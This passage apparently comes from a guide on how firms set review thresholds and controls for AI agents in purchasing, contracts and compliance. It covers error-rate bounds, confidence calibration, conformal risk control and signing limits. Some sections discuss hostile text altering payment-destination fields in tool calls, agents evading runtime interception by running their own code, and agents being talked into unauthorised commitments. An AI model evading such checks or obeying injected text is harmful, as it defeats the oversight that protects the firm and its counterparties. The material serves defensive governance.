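If the law requires a person to take part in a decision, that requirement applies even if the review costs more than it saves.

Expected loss is also a poor guide when a single error could bankrupt the firm. Suppose one payment in a million goes wrong in a way that costs $20 million, and a reviewer would catch 70% of those cases. A review would save $14 on average, so the rule would not require one that costs $35. But a company with $10 million in capital would not survive the error, and if it makes 10,000 such payments a year without review, its annual risk of bankruptcy is 1%. The formula suits losses that a firm can absorb many times over, so the firm should first set a ceiling on the loss an agent may risk without approval, and apply the formula only below that ceiling.

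Averaged test scores can hide a serious failure, just as added risk scores can. An invoice reader might get every description right and still misplace a decimal point. Lonkar therefore proposes a separate maximum error rate for each critical item, such as amounts, account identifiers and currencies. A system has to meet all of these limits before its average score is considered.

### Estimating the error rate

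To estimate *p*, a firm can have an expert check a random sample of the agent's work. Two errors in 100 orders gives an estimate of 2%, but a count that small depends heavily on chance. An agent with a true error rate of 6.2% would make two or fewer errors in about one such sample in 20, so 6.2% is the 95% upper bound. Using that rate instead of 2% lowers the threshold from $2,500 to about $800. A firm deciding whether to give an agent more freedom should use the upper bound, because if it underestimates *p*, the agent will make more errors than expected in actions that nobody reviews.

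The true error rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no errors. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* cases in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the exact upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which Lonkar also uses. For large *n*, this bound is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean cases, no errors | 95% upper bound on *p* | Break-even loss at *d* = 0.7 and *c* = $35 |
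|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $190 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $1,700 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $50,000 |

About 300 cases without an error therefore support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. A purchasing department can collect 300 orders in a month or two. A board that makes two or three strategic decisions a year would need about four years to collect ten, and ten without an error would still be compatible with an error rate of 26%. An agent that gave bad advice one time in four would have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right.

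These bounds assume that the cases are independent. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template are not, since an agent that can read the first can probably read them all. A firm that tests an agent on 300 invoices from four suppliers may learn little more about how the agent will handle a fifth supplier than if it had tested one invoice from each.

The bounds also assume that the checker finds every error. If the checker catches only 70%, a clean sample of 300 supports an upper bound of about 1.4%, and the firm needs about 430 clean cases to bring the bound back to 1%. In compliance work, a wrongly closed alert produces no complaint, so the firm has to check a sample of closed alerts rather than count unchecked ones as clean.

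### Long tasks and different kinds of task

Accuracy on single steps is a poor guide to accuracy on a whole task. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance of success and any failure spoils the result, the chance of a correct result is 0.99^10, or about 90%. This raises *p* in the formula from 1% to nearly 10% and lowers the threshold from $5,000 to about $520. A 99% chance over ten steps would require 99.9% accuracy on each step. Over 100 steps at 99% accuracy, the chance of a correct result is 37%.

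The multiplication is only a rough model because it assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never repairs a mistake. An agent that rereads the quote before sending the order may notice that it picked the draft price. An agent that chose the wrong supplier at step two may carry out the other eight steps perfectly and still buy the wrong gloves. It is safer to measure errors in the final results of complete tasks similar in length to those the agent will handle.

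The firm also has to measure *p* separately for each kind of task. OpenAI published success rates for its own coding agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October the agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. Using the average of about 52% for both would greatly underestimate the agents' success at monitoring and overestimate it at writing serving code. These figures all come from work inside one company.

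The agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise. A firm's own error rates can shift for the same reason, as staff learn which requests the agent handles well.

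These percentages can't be used directly in the formula, because *p* covers only errors that would take effect if nobody reviewed them, and a task that an agent fails to finish alone is often visibly unfinished. For example, a monitoring agent that gives up and calls an engineer has failed by OpenAI's measure but done the firm very little harm. A purchasing or compliance department can still conclude from the figures that success on one kind of work is weak evidence about another, even for the same agents and users.

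### Thresholds on stated confidence

So far *p* has been one number for a whole class of actions. If software could estimate it for each action, the firm could review the doubtful ones and let the agent take the others without approval. For an order where an error would cost $10,000, the rule lets the agent act alone if *p* is below 35/(0.7 × 10,000), or 0.5%, which means the order must have more than a 99.5% chance of being correct.

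The idea comes from pattern recognition, where Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a system should refuse to classify an item. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which an error carries a loss of 1 and a refusal a loss of 0.2. The system answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and otherwise refuses. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) sets out the general rule that the system refuses whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from refusing. Sending an order to a perfect reviewer is a refusal in this sense, and the loss is the cost of the review.

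Chow's rule is optimal only when the true probabilities are known, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says is impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a different threshold for each class of item.

Language models' stated confidence is often very inaccurate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult coding tasks, then asked agents built on each model how likely that model's solutions were to be correct. Agents based on Gemini 3 Pro gave an average estimate of 77%, but only 22% of the solutions worked. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced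 all three, so the gap may have changed, and a firm has to measure it on the model it uses.

The agents' stated confidence has two faults. One is poor calibration, which means that stated confidence does not match the success rate. This is fairly easy to fix with data on past results. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple statistical correction reduced the average gap to about one percentage point. The other is poor discrimination, which means that an agent is about as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, and this kind of correction does not fix it. An agent that succeeds on 35% of tasks and reports 35% confidence for every task is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer still can't tell which results to check. In this study, the agents' confidence after seeing a solution separated successes from failures only slightly better than chance. Asking them to look for bugs before stating their confidence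 reduced overconfidence and seemed to improve discrimination for two of the three models, though with only 100 tasks the improvement in discrimination could be due to chance.

Training an agent on outcomes might help more. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent trained to match its confidence at each step to whether the whole attempt succeeded. Its calibration error in a simulated environment fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it did not become worse at the tasks. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent like this would be more useful for sending whole tasks to a person at the start than for spotting a single bad order in a routine batch.

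An agent also has to weigh its confidence against the costs of making an error and of handing the decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, telling them how accurate a prediction was likely to be and letting them act or hand over. Some models were as likely to act as to hand over at an accuracy of about 54%, and others only above 91%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted where this point would be. When an error cost four times as much as handing over, the right threshold was 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 65% of cases by default, and in 87% when the researchers stated the costs and gave it more room to reason. Having ordinary software compare the confidence score with the threshold is simpler and easier to audit than leaving the comparison to the model.

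In the same study, GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but under some conditions it was up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high. A firm that checked only the average would have wrongly concluded that the model was well calibrated.

### Statistical guarantees and their limits

Newer methods use the confidence score only to rank cases, and set the threshold using past cases whose correct answers are known. In conformal risk control, the best-known of these methods, the firm picks a limit on the share of cases that are both wrong and unreviewed, say 1%. It then lowers the confidence threshold step by step for as long as (errors let through + 1) / (past cases + 1) is at most 1%. With 999 past orders, this allows up to nine errors. If new orders resemble the old ones, the chance that the next order is both wrong and unreviewed is then at most 1%,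 however badly calibrated the score is. A poor score only increases the number of cases that people must review.

The method needs at least 99 cases to support a 1% limit, even if the sample has no errors, because the lowest limit it can support with *n* cases is 1/(*n* + 1).

A limit on the average failure rate can also hide a concentration of failures. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied agents' tool calls in which hostile text may have changed a field. Fields that set a destination, such as a recipient or payment account, made up about 12% of all fields. If all the failures fell in these fields, a 1% limit across all fields could allow violations in about 8% of them. On one set of tests, a method with a 10% overall limit had a violation rate of only 2.9%, but it let through every attacked destination field. The remedy is to set a separate limit for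 payment accounts and collect enough examples of them.

Firms often want to limit the error rate among the actions an agent takes alone, rather than among all its actions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the smallest share of actions that people must review to meet such a limit. If an agent gets 5% of invoices wrong and the firm will accept 1% among those the agent handles alone, people must review at least 4% of invoices. That minimum is enough only if a score ranks every wrong invoice as more doubtful than every correct one. The models in the paper reported average confidence of 74% to 97% on tasks where their error rates ran from 3% to 80%, so a firm should expect to review considerably more than the minimum.

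In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a model's error rate on a live stream of medical exam questions was above the permitted 20% or 25%. Four methods with guarantees did not let it act, while five others exceeded the limit in all 20 runs. On mathematics problems with a 40% limit, the paper's own method released 88% of the answers at the easiest level and 6% at the hardest. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone, with the user setting a limit on the rate of harmful actions. If an agent does nothing under such a limit, the department that bought it may think it is broken, and there will be pressure to raise the limit.

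The guarantee no longer holds when the inputs change. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the models' error rate was above the target. With those thresholds, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers, and a common method for adjusting thresholds over time did no better. A monitor given the true result of every case avoided the problem by certifying none of the 16. For a purchasing agent, the change could be a new supplier's invoice layout or an update to the underlying model. Invoices and deliveries eventually provide the true results such a monitor needs, though not necessarily for every order. For an agent that advises on market entry, those results would take years to arrive.

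### Limits across many actions

A threshold on single actions does not limit the total loss from many of them. Suppose an agent keeps using an expired price list, and the firm overpays by $2,000 on each order. Every error is below the $2,500 threshold, so nobody reviews the orders. If the agent places 20 orders a day and a monthly report reveals the problem after 20 working days, the firm loses $800,000 over 400 orders.

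The formula can be right on average and still allow a long run of errors. A 2% error rate could mean 20 unrelated mistakes in 1,000 orders, or no mistakes for months followed by hundreds in a row. The second pattern is more likely with software than with a department of buyers, because every copy of an agent reads the same price list with the same instructions. A firm can calculate its exposure by multiplying the largest loss a single unreviewed action can cause by the number of actions before somebody would notice. If it can tolerate a loss of $50,000 and an error can cost $2,000, someone has to check a sample after at most 25 orders, or the agent has to stop there.

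The total should cover all decisions that might share a source of error, such as the same supplier, price source or agent version. A 30-day total for each supplier would also catch a $600 glove request that an agent splits into three $200 orders.

Errors can also spread when one unreviewed action feeds another. For example, an agent may enter a wrong price that a second agent uses for a forecast. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the expected harm per action rise with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review every action when the expected harm exceeds the review cost, and none when it is lower. If they do spread, reviewing some actions can reduce the total cost even when a single unreviewed action costs less than a review. In the paper's examples, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions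 unreviewed when the harm is a third of the review cost, and 8% when it is four-fifths. These percentages are illustrations rather than targets, because it is hard to measure how fast errors spread in a particular firm.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) applies rules to an agent's whole sequence of actions. Ordinary permissions allow or forbid each action regardless of what came before, so the same rule covers a harmless email and one that the agent sends just after reading personnel files.

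In this scheme, a separate program intercepts each action before it happens. Every rule takes four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes and a shared record of what the firm's other agents have done. The rule then returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the action would break it. Most rules return only 0 or 1. For instance, one returns 1 if a high-risk agent tries to act outside the firm and its earlier steps include no human approval. Another blocks an agent from using data on one side of an information barrier if it has already read data from the other side. A cumulative spending limit would fit the same form, with the running total kept in the shared record.

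The program then combines the probabilities the rules return, π₁, π₂ and so on, into the chance of breaking at least one rule, 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, so two rules at 10% and 20% give 28%. Depending on the combined probability, the program lets the action pass, steers the agent (by adding a hint or asking a person for approval) or blocks the action and ends the task. Across all its agents, the firm tries to complete as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected number of tasks that break a rule below a budget, *B*. A shared budget limits the total across agents, which judging each agent separately would not do, and counting useful work keeps the firm from meeting the budget by blocking everything.

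*B* counts violations rather than dollars, so in its basic form a late report and a leaked customer file are treated the same, although Kaptein and colleagues note that a firm could add costs. The scheme also does not settle which tasks to stop when the budget runs out. Adding rules can block an action that none of them would have stopped alone, since twenty rules that each return a 5% chance of a violation combine to 64%. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running new rules in a mode that only records what they would have done.

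The paper contains no experiment, and two of its authors work for Kyvvu, a company that sells software of this kind. The scores in Kyvvu's product indicate how serious a concern is, but nobody has yet checked them against actual rates of violation, so a firm can't use them to work out whether it is within its budget. The scheme also depends on intercepting every action, which an agent that can write and run its own code may evade. Slow changes in behaviour can also stay below the limit at each step. The yes-or-no rules are more reliable because a program can add up orders or check for a recorded approval without estimating any probability. A firm can therefore use them while it is still collecting the data for the other rules.

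## Contract actions: reviewing, negotiating, signing and renewing

An agent can do most of the work on a contract, such as reading a supplier's draft, comparing it with policy and proposing changes, and a person can still discard all of it. Once the agent accepts an offer, however, the supplier gains rights that the firm cannot revoke. A firm should therefore grant authority to draft separately from authority to commit, and it can base the authority to commit on the signing limits it already sets for employees.

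Suppose the firm that buys gloves order by order decides to sign a one-year supply contract worth $30,000. The table illustrates how the work could be divided at each step, but nobody has tested this division in practice.

| Step | What the agent may do alone | What to test | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Compare clauses with policy, flag problems, propose edits | Missed violations, counted separately from false alarms | A lawyer or contract manager, for any departure from policy |
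| Negotiation | Exchange proposals within set limits | Whether it keeps to the limits and makes no false statements | Whoever could sign the resulting contract, for any exception |
| Commitment | Send small orders to approved suppliers on standard terms | Whether it can be talked into committing without authority | A person whose signing limit covers the total |
| Performance | Match invoices to the contract, query differences | Known errors planted among real invoices | The budget holder, for disputed payments, changes and waivers |
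| Renewal | Track dates, collect prices and usage, draft notices | Notice dates, including in amended contracts | The same person as for a new contract of that size |

### Reviewing clauses

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can build agents for business tasks, including contract review. For that task, the model questions a simulated business user about the requirements, builds a review agent and submits it. The agent reviews 50 commercial contracts that the model has not seen. Each contract comes with one of four policy profiles, such as "risk-averse" or "IP-protective", which determines the rules that apply.

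The agent returns an overall verdict, a list of violations and a list of clauses it finds too ambiguous to rule on. Finding the right violations counts for 40% of the score, the rationale for 30%, the quoted evidence for 20% and the verdict for 10%. A language model grades the rationale and a program grades the rest.

The violations part is an F1 score, which balances missed violations against false alarms. If a contract has four violations and the agent reports five, of which three are right, 60% of its reports are correct, it has found 75% of the violations, and its F1 score is 67%. F1 gives misses and false alarms equal weight, although a missed clause on unlimited liability usually costs a buyer far more than ten minutes spent on a false alarm.

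Each model built three agents. The main result is the lowest of the three scores on each contract, averaged over the 50 contracts. The best was 60%, from Claude Opus 4.8 working in Claude Code. In the researchers' own build software, with a self-improvement step switched on, Claude Opus 5's agents averaged 54%, but the lowest scores on each contract averaged only 27%. Agents that the same model built from the same brief could therefore score quite differently on the same contract, so a firm has to test the particular agent it will use.

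Two people also built review agents with help from Opus 4.8, and their agents scored 43% and 66%. The agents that Opus 4.8 built alone averaged 35%. A review agent can't apply a policy that its builder never asked about, and across all the tasks, the human builders drew out 83% of the requirements from the simulated user, compared with 65% for the best model.

In *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues (2025) worked with the utility Con Edison on clauses that change during negotiation. Of their 430 revised clauses, 287 were labelled acceptable and 143 unacceptable, but only 24 came from a curated set with known labels. The rest came from 20 past contracts with no direct record of which revisions the company had found acceptable, so the researchers labelled a revision unacceptable if the tracked changes showed further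 edits and acceptable otherwise. Their best classifier, trained on synthetic examples, labelled 84.7% of the revisions correctly, compared with the 67% that a program would have scored by calling every revision acceptable.

The accuracy and F1 score together imply that this classifier let through about 43 of the 143 unacceptable revisions, or 30%, and wrongly flagged about 23 acceptable ones. A small language model without task-specific training was much less accurate (65.7%). By the same calculation, it let through only about 19 unacceptable revisions but wrongly flagged about 129 acceptable ones. The less accurate system is the better choice if missing an unacceptable revision is more than about four and a half times as bad as wrongly flagging an acceptable one.

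The Con Edison system also rewrites the clauses it flags, and the classifier rated 82% of the rewrites acceptable. The researchers trained the rewriting model with the same classifier's scores, so this figure mostly shows that the training worked. No lawyers or suppliers judged the rewrites.

Neither evaluation tests whether an agent stays within its authority. An agent could flag every bad clause and then reply "agreed" to the supplier. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites research in which models that refused a harmful request in text did not reliably refuse to carry it out with a tool. A test of authority therefore has to check what the other party receives. For the glove contract, a tester playing the supplier could write that a one-word reply will hold the price until Friday, or send a changed version after the manager has approved the previous one. The agent passes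 if the tester receives no acceptance.

### Negotiating

An agent's messages can cost a firm money even if they never lead to a contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, although the airline had no such policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this in February 2024. It awarded the passenger $650.88 because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

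The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, as Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) explains, although the case is often cited as if the chatbot had made a contract. A small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, but the case is still a useful warning for negotiation. Suppose an agent tells the glove supplier that the firm will need 10,000 pairs next year, and the supplier buys material in reliance on that statement. The supplier may have a claim even if the agent could only send email and had no tool for placing orders.

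As a precaution, a firm can state in every negotiating message that nothing binds it until an authorised person signs. It can also keep its highest acceptable price out of the agent's instructions, since a supplier may get the agent to reveal it. Ordinary software can store that figure and check each offer against it before the offer is sent.

Clause-review scores do not show how well an agent negotiates, because those tests have no counterparty. A firm can find out by randomly assigning similar small contracts to the agent or to a human buyer. It should compare results for all the suppliers in each group, including those that walked away, because an agent that reaches deals only with easy suppliers will look good if only completed deals are counted. The discount from the supplier's opening price is a poor measure, because suppliers who expect to negotiate with software can open higher. The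 comparison should also run long enough to include deliveries, in case the lower price came with late or poor-quality goods.

### When an agent's act binds the firm

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which covers automated contracts, dates from 1999, before today's language models. Every US state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts version, published by the General Court as *Section 14*, provides that two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms, and that an electronic agent and a person can also form one. Other contract law still determines the terms and whether either side can escape them.

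UETA's drafters answered the objection that a machine cannot intend anything by attributing the intention to the people who program and use it. Their example was a computer that orders goods when stock falls to a set level. A language model is less predictable than that, and lawyers have asked whether its output can express the user's will. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* nonetheless treats UETA as applying to purchases by agents built on language models.

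UETA gives a firm little help when its own agent makes a mistake. It protects a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as a customer who types the wrong quantity into a firm's sales system. That person may be able to undo the error if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it and the person reports it promptly and returns the goods. Errors by the firm's own agent fall under the general law of mistake.

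The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) explicitly covers systems whose output can vary even when the input is the same. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, drafted it as a template, so it has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attributing the system's actions, each action counts as that of the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected.

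An optional article softens this by preventing the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If an agent orders 6,000 pairs of gloves from a supplier that has always sold the firm 60 at a time, the order might meet both conditions. If the agent instead pays last year's price, 10% above the current one, the supplier may have no reason to suspect an error, and the firm is probably bound by the order. Many costly errors look like ordinary business to the other party. A firm that has measured its agent's error rate may also find it harder to argue that it could not have expected an error.

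The word "agent" causes confusion here, because in law an agent is a person who acts for another. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, who prepared a leading restatement of US agency law. DeMott argues that an AI agent is a tool of the firm that deploys it. It has no legal capacity, owes no duties and has no assets, so the firm cannot recover its losses from the software as it might from an employee who exceeded their authority. The firm may have a claim against the software's supplier, depending on their contract.

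DeMott suggests that courts could still borrow the idea of apparent authority, under which a principal is responsible for an agent who reasonably seems to have authority. Mik doubts that courts need this idea or that it always fits, since someone using a company's website may see only the company and no separate agent. For a purchasing department, the two views often have the same result. A supplier that doesn't know about the agent's internal limit can probably hold the firm to a deal that exceeds it.

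A prominent 2026 court ruling on AI agents concerned their access to a website, not whether their contracts are binding. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose agent shops through customers' Amazon accounts. In March a district court held that customers' consent might not be enough to authorise the agent once Amazon had refused it access (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court vacated the order against Perplexity and sent the case back, according to Alex Goryachev. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) concludes that computer-access claims may be harder to sustain when an agent works through the customer's own account and device, but that retailers can still try to enforce their terms of service. A firm should therefore read a supplier's website terms before letting an agent order there.

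### Why a promise is hard to take back

Once the supplier has accepted an order, deleting it from the firm's database does not end the contract. The supplier has its own copy, and may already have packed the goods or turned away another customer. To end the contract, the firm needs a cancellation clause, the supplier's consent or a legal ground such as mistake. Otherwise it can refuse delivery and pay damages. A test that restores the database after each run will not measure this cost.

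The firm can make some promises easier to reverse by agreeing on rules with the other party beforehand. A framework agreement with the glove supplier could allow free cancellation for 24 hours, or say that an order above $25,000 binds the firm only if it carries an approval code from a named manager. The Model Law expressly allows parties to agree on how to attribute automated actions. The approval-code clause also gives the firm's internal limit an effect outside the firm, because the supplier now knows about it.

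### Carrying signing limits over to an agent

Many firms already have a schedule that sets how much each role may sign for. For example, buyers might be able to sign for up to $5,000, department managers for up to $50,000 and the finance director for anything larger. An agent should not have its own entry in this schedule, because it acts for somebody. If it could sign for more than that person can, a buyer could avoid the $5,000 limit by asking the agent to sign.

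The agent can then act alone up to the limit of the person it is working for or the approval threshold calculated in the previous section, whichever is lower. In one example, that threshold was a $25,000 order.

| Total commitment | Agent working for a buyer | Agent working for a department manager |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $5,000 | Agent sends | Agent sends |
| $5,000 to $25,000 | Manager approves | Agent sends |
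| $25,000 to $50,000 | Manager approves | Manager approves |
| Above $50,000 | Finance director approves | Finance director approves |

The $30,000 glove contract needs the manager's approval in either case. The figures should cover the whole commitment, including minimum purchases and exit fees. A $900 monthly subscription with a three-year term is a $32,400 commitment, even though its first invoice is well within a buyer's limit.

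Schedules written for employees may not mention actions that a sensible buyer would ask about first, such as accepting a supplier's terms by clicking a button, agreeing to a price by email or waiving a late-delivery penalty. An agent needs an explicit rule for each. Some clauses, such as a promise to cover all of a supplier's legal losses, have no dollar value to compare with a limit, so they should go to a lawyer whatever the contract is worth.

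The firm must also separate the two kinds of authority in its software. The agent's own account can write drafts, while a separate program holds the credentials for sending orders and signing documents. That program releases a contract only if the manager has approved that exact text, so if one clause changes after approval, the contract goes back to the manager. The agent's outgoing email needs similar control, since two short emails can form a contract under US law.

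### Checks before an order leaves

Koch and Wellbrock show where such checks belong in a purchasing process. Their agent extracts the requester, amount, urgency and category from a request, then looks up approved suppliers, contract terms and the remaining budget. Next, it works out which spending limit applies and whether the requester has enough authority. If the amount is over the limit or the purchase is an exception, the agent pauses until a person approves. It sends the order only after these checks, then stores the evidence.

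One way to decide whether software can enforce a rule before an action is to check whether it can observe the event in time, whether the rule is clear enough to automate, and whether stepping in would reduce the risk without defeating the task. A rule that fails one of these tests may still suit a later audit if the records are good enough to reconstruct what happened.

By this test, software can block orders to suppliers that are not on the approved list, hold purchases above a limit until a person approves them, and keep the agent out of systems unrelated to purchasing. It cannot decide whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly, because people disagree about what fairness requires, so that needs human judgement and periodic audits. The requirement that someone can trace and replay every action needs both software and an auditor, because the software has to capture the evidence at the time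 and the auditor can only judge later whether it is complete.

A rule can fail even when it is built into the system. In one of Koch and Wellbrock's examples, the agent reads an out-of-date supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to a supplier that is no longer approved, because nothing checks the current list of approved suppliers when the order is sent. In another, a rule blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one the firm needs in an emergency. To prevent both, a firm has to check the current list just before sending each order and give a named person the power to make exceptions.

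These rules would also allow the glove order from the first section, which used an unapproved draft price. Catching it also requires checking that the price matches a current approved quote.

Koch and Wellbrock list seven items of evidence as a minimum for any action that changes a system's state and has consequences outside that system. The examples apply the seven items to the glove contract.

| Evidence | Example for the glove contract |
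|---|---|
| Identity and scope of authority | The agent's account, the manager it acts for and the manager's $50,000 limit |
| Rule applied and its result | Version 4 of the spending rule, result "approval required" |
| State before the action | The supplier list and remaining budget as they stood at that moment |
| Proposed action in full | The recipient, quantity, price and contract text to be sent |
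| Outcome of the check, including any exception | The manager's approval of that text |
| Reference to the effect outside | The order number and the ID of the message to the supplier |
| Link to the full trace | A pointer to the agent's logged steps, with proof that the check ran if needed |

In a third example of failure, the system records that an order was approved, but not who approved it or what information they had. The purchase may have been proper, but the firm cannot show that it was. For contracts, the list of what to record should also include the supplier's reply, since disputes often depend on what the other side accepted. The section on records covers how long to keep such records and how to protect them.

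The scenario is a worked example that Koch and Wellbrock drew from 24 sources, and they did not test it in an experiment. They propose that firms with complete evidence will spend less on resolving disputes, and leave this for others to test.

### Deliveries, invoices and renewal

After signing, the agent's main job is to compare what arrives with what the supplier promised. In another AppSci-Bench task, the agent checks 60 invoices against contracts and company policy. It gets credit for flagging the right invoices, with extra weight on not missing any, and for naming and explaining each fault. The builder sees no examples of several types of fault, so it has to ask the business user about them.

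Both people who attempted the invoice-checking task built agents that scored 99%. Agents built by Opus 4.8 averaged 72%, with large differences between builds. For Opus 5, the average of the lowest scores was 97% in one setting of the researchers' software and 26% in another. These models can evidently handle invoice checking, but a firm can't assume that an agent will do it well because another agent built on the same model did. The firm should test the agent on a batch of invoices with planted errors, and repeat the test after every rebuild.

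An agent may change a contract by agreeing to a late delivery or a higher price, whereas paying a correct invoice only carries it out. The agent can ask the supplier why the delivery or price differs from the contract, but a change needs approval from someone with the authority to sign the new terms.

Checks on an agent's outgoing actions cannot catch a missed notice deadline, because there is no tool call to block. Suppose the glove contract ends on 31 December and renews for another year unless the firm gives 60 days' notice. If the agent does nothing by 1 November, the firm is committed to another $30,000. The firm needs an ordinary calendar program that warns a named person well before the deadline, whether or not the agent is working. A person should check the deadline when the contract is signed, since an amendment may have moved it.

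A firm can also receive a notice that nobody has read. Under UETA, a message generally counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient has designated for such messages, in a form that the system can process, even if no individual knows it is there. If the glove supplier sends a valid notice of a price rise to an inbox that only the agent monitors, the firm has received it. DeMott considers whether treating AI systems as legal agents could also mean treating a firm as knowing the material facts its agent knows. Mik urges caution, because nobody can easily extract what a language model "knows". The practical answer under either view is to make the agent forward every notice to a person and to test it with notices buried in routine correspondence.

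When the agent recommends renewal, the manager should decide again whether to approve the contract, because renewing it is a new commitment for the full $30,000. The firm may need fewer gloves or be able to get a better price. The agent can collect records of the year's orders and late deliveries, along with competing quotes, to inform that decision.

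## Compliance responses: alerts, data requests and regulators' questions

In compliance work, a firm usually finds out when it has done too much to meet a legal duty, but not when it has done too little. If an agent escalates an innocent customer's alert, an analyst spends an afternoon on it and finds nothing, but nobody looks at the account again if the agent closes a money launderer's alert. Data requests and regulators' questions have a milder version of this problem, because a reader cannot easily spot a missing document.

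| | Money-laundering alert | Request for personal data | Regulator's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | US: 30 days after detecting reportable facts, 60 if there is no suspect | EU: one month, plus two for complex requests | Set by the regulator |
| Cost of doing too much | Wasted investigation, trouble for an innocent customer | Somebody else's data leaves the firm for good | The firm hands over legal advice or admits something untrue |
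| Cost of doing too little | The crime continues, with a possible penalty later | Complaint, investigation, fine | Penalty for withholding information |
| What a named person does | Decides whether to report, and approves most closures | Approves the file before release | Signs the reply |

The last row is a recommended division of work. The law seldom says in this much detail who must decide.

### Triaging an alert

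Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500, $9,800 and $9,600 in cash on three days in one week. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Splitting a sum to avoid that report is a crime called structuring, so the bank's monitoring software raises an alert. An agent collects the café's past deposits and card sales, the owner's customer profile, earlier alerts and any news coverage. It then recommends closing the alert, monitoring the account or escalating to an investigator. If the investigator finds grounds for suspicion, the bank files a suspicious activity report.

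Deposits just under $10,000 do not by themselves require a report, according to answers issued jointly by FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, and the banking regulators. A bank must report when at least $5,000 is involved and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is evading the rules, among other grounds. The agent therefore has to look for a reason behind the pattern. The alert is probably a false alarm if the café has banked about $29,000 a week for years, but an investigator should see it if the café's cash takings have tripled while card sales stayed flat.

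The 30 days start when the bank first detects facts that may justify a report. The safer assumption is that detection happens on the day the agent puts those facts in the file, even if nobody opens the file for three weeks.

FinCEN says that banks need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, and that a short statement is usually enough if they choose to. A bank that uses an agent should still record the reasons for every closed alert, because it can't ask the agent for them a year later and reviewers need them to check the decision.

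The European Union's (2024) money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, allows firms to adopt decisions from automated processes, including AI systems, under certain conditions. For example, a decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer needs meaningful human intervention, so an agent could recommend closing the café's account, but a person would have to decide.

### Answering a request for personal data

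Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask a firm for a copy of the data it holds about them, and the firm has one month to answer. It can take two more months for complex or numerous requests if it tells the person within the first month. California's privacy law allows 45 days, with a possible 45-day extension. The request needs no special form, so a sentence in the middle of a complaint can start the response period, and an agent that handles complaints has to recognise it.

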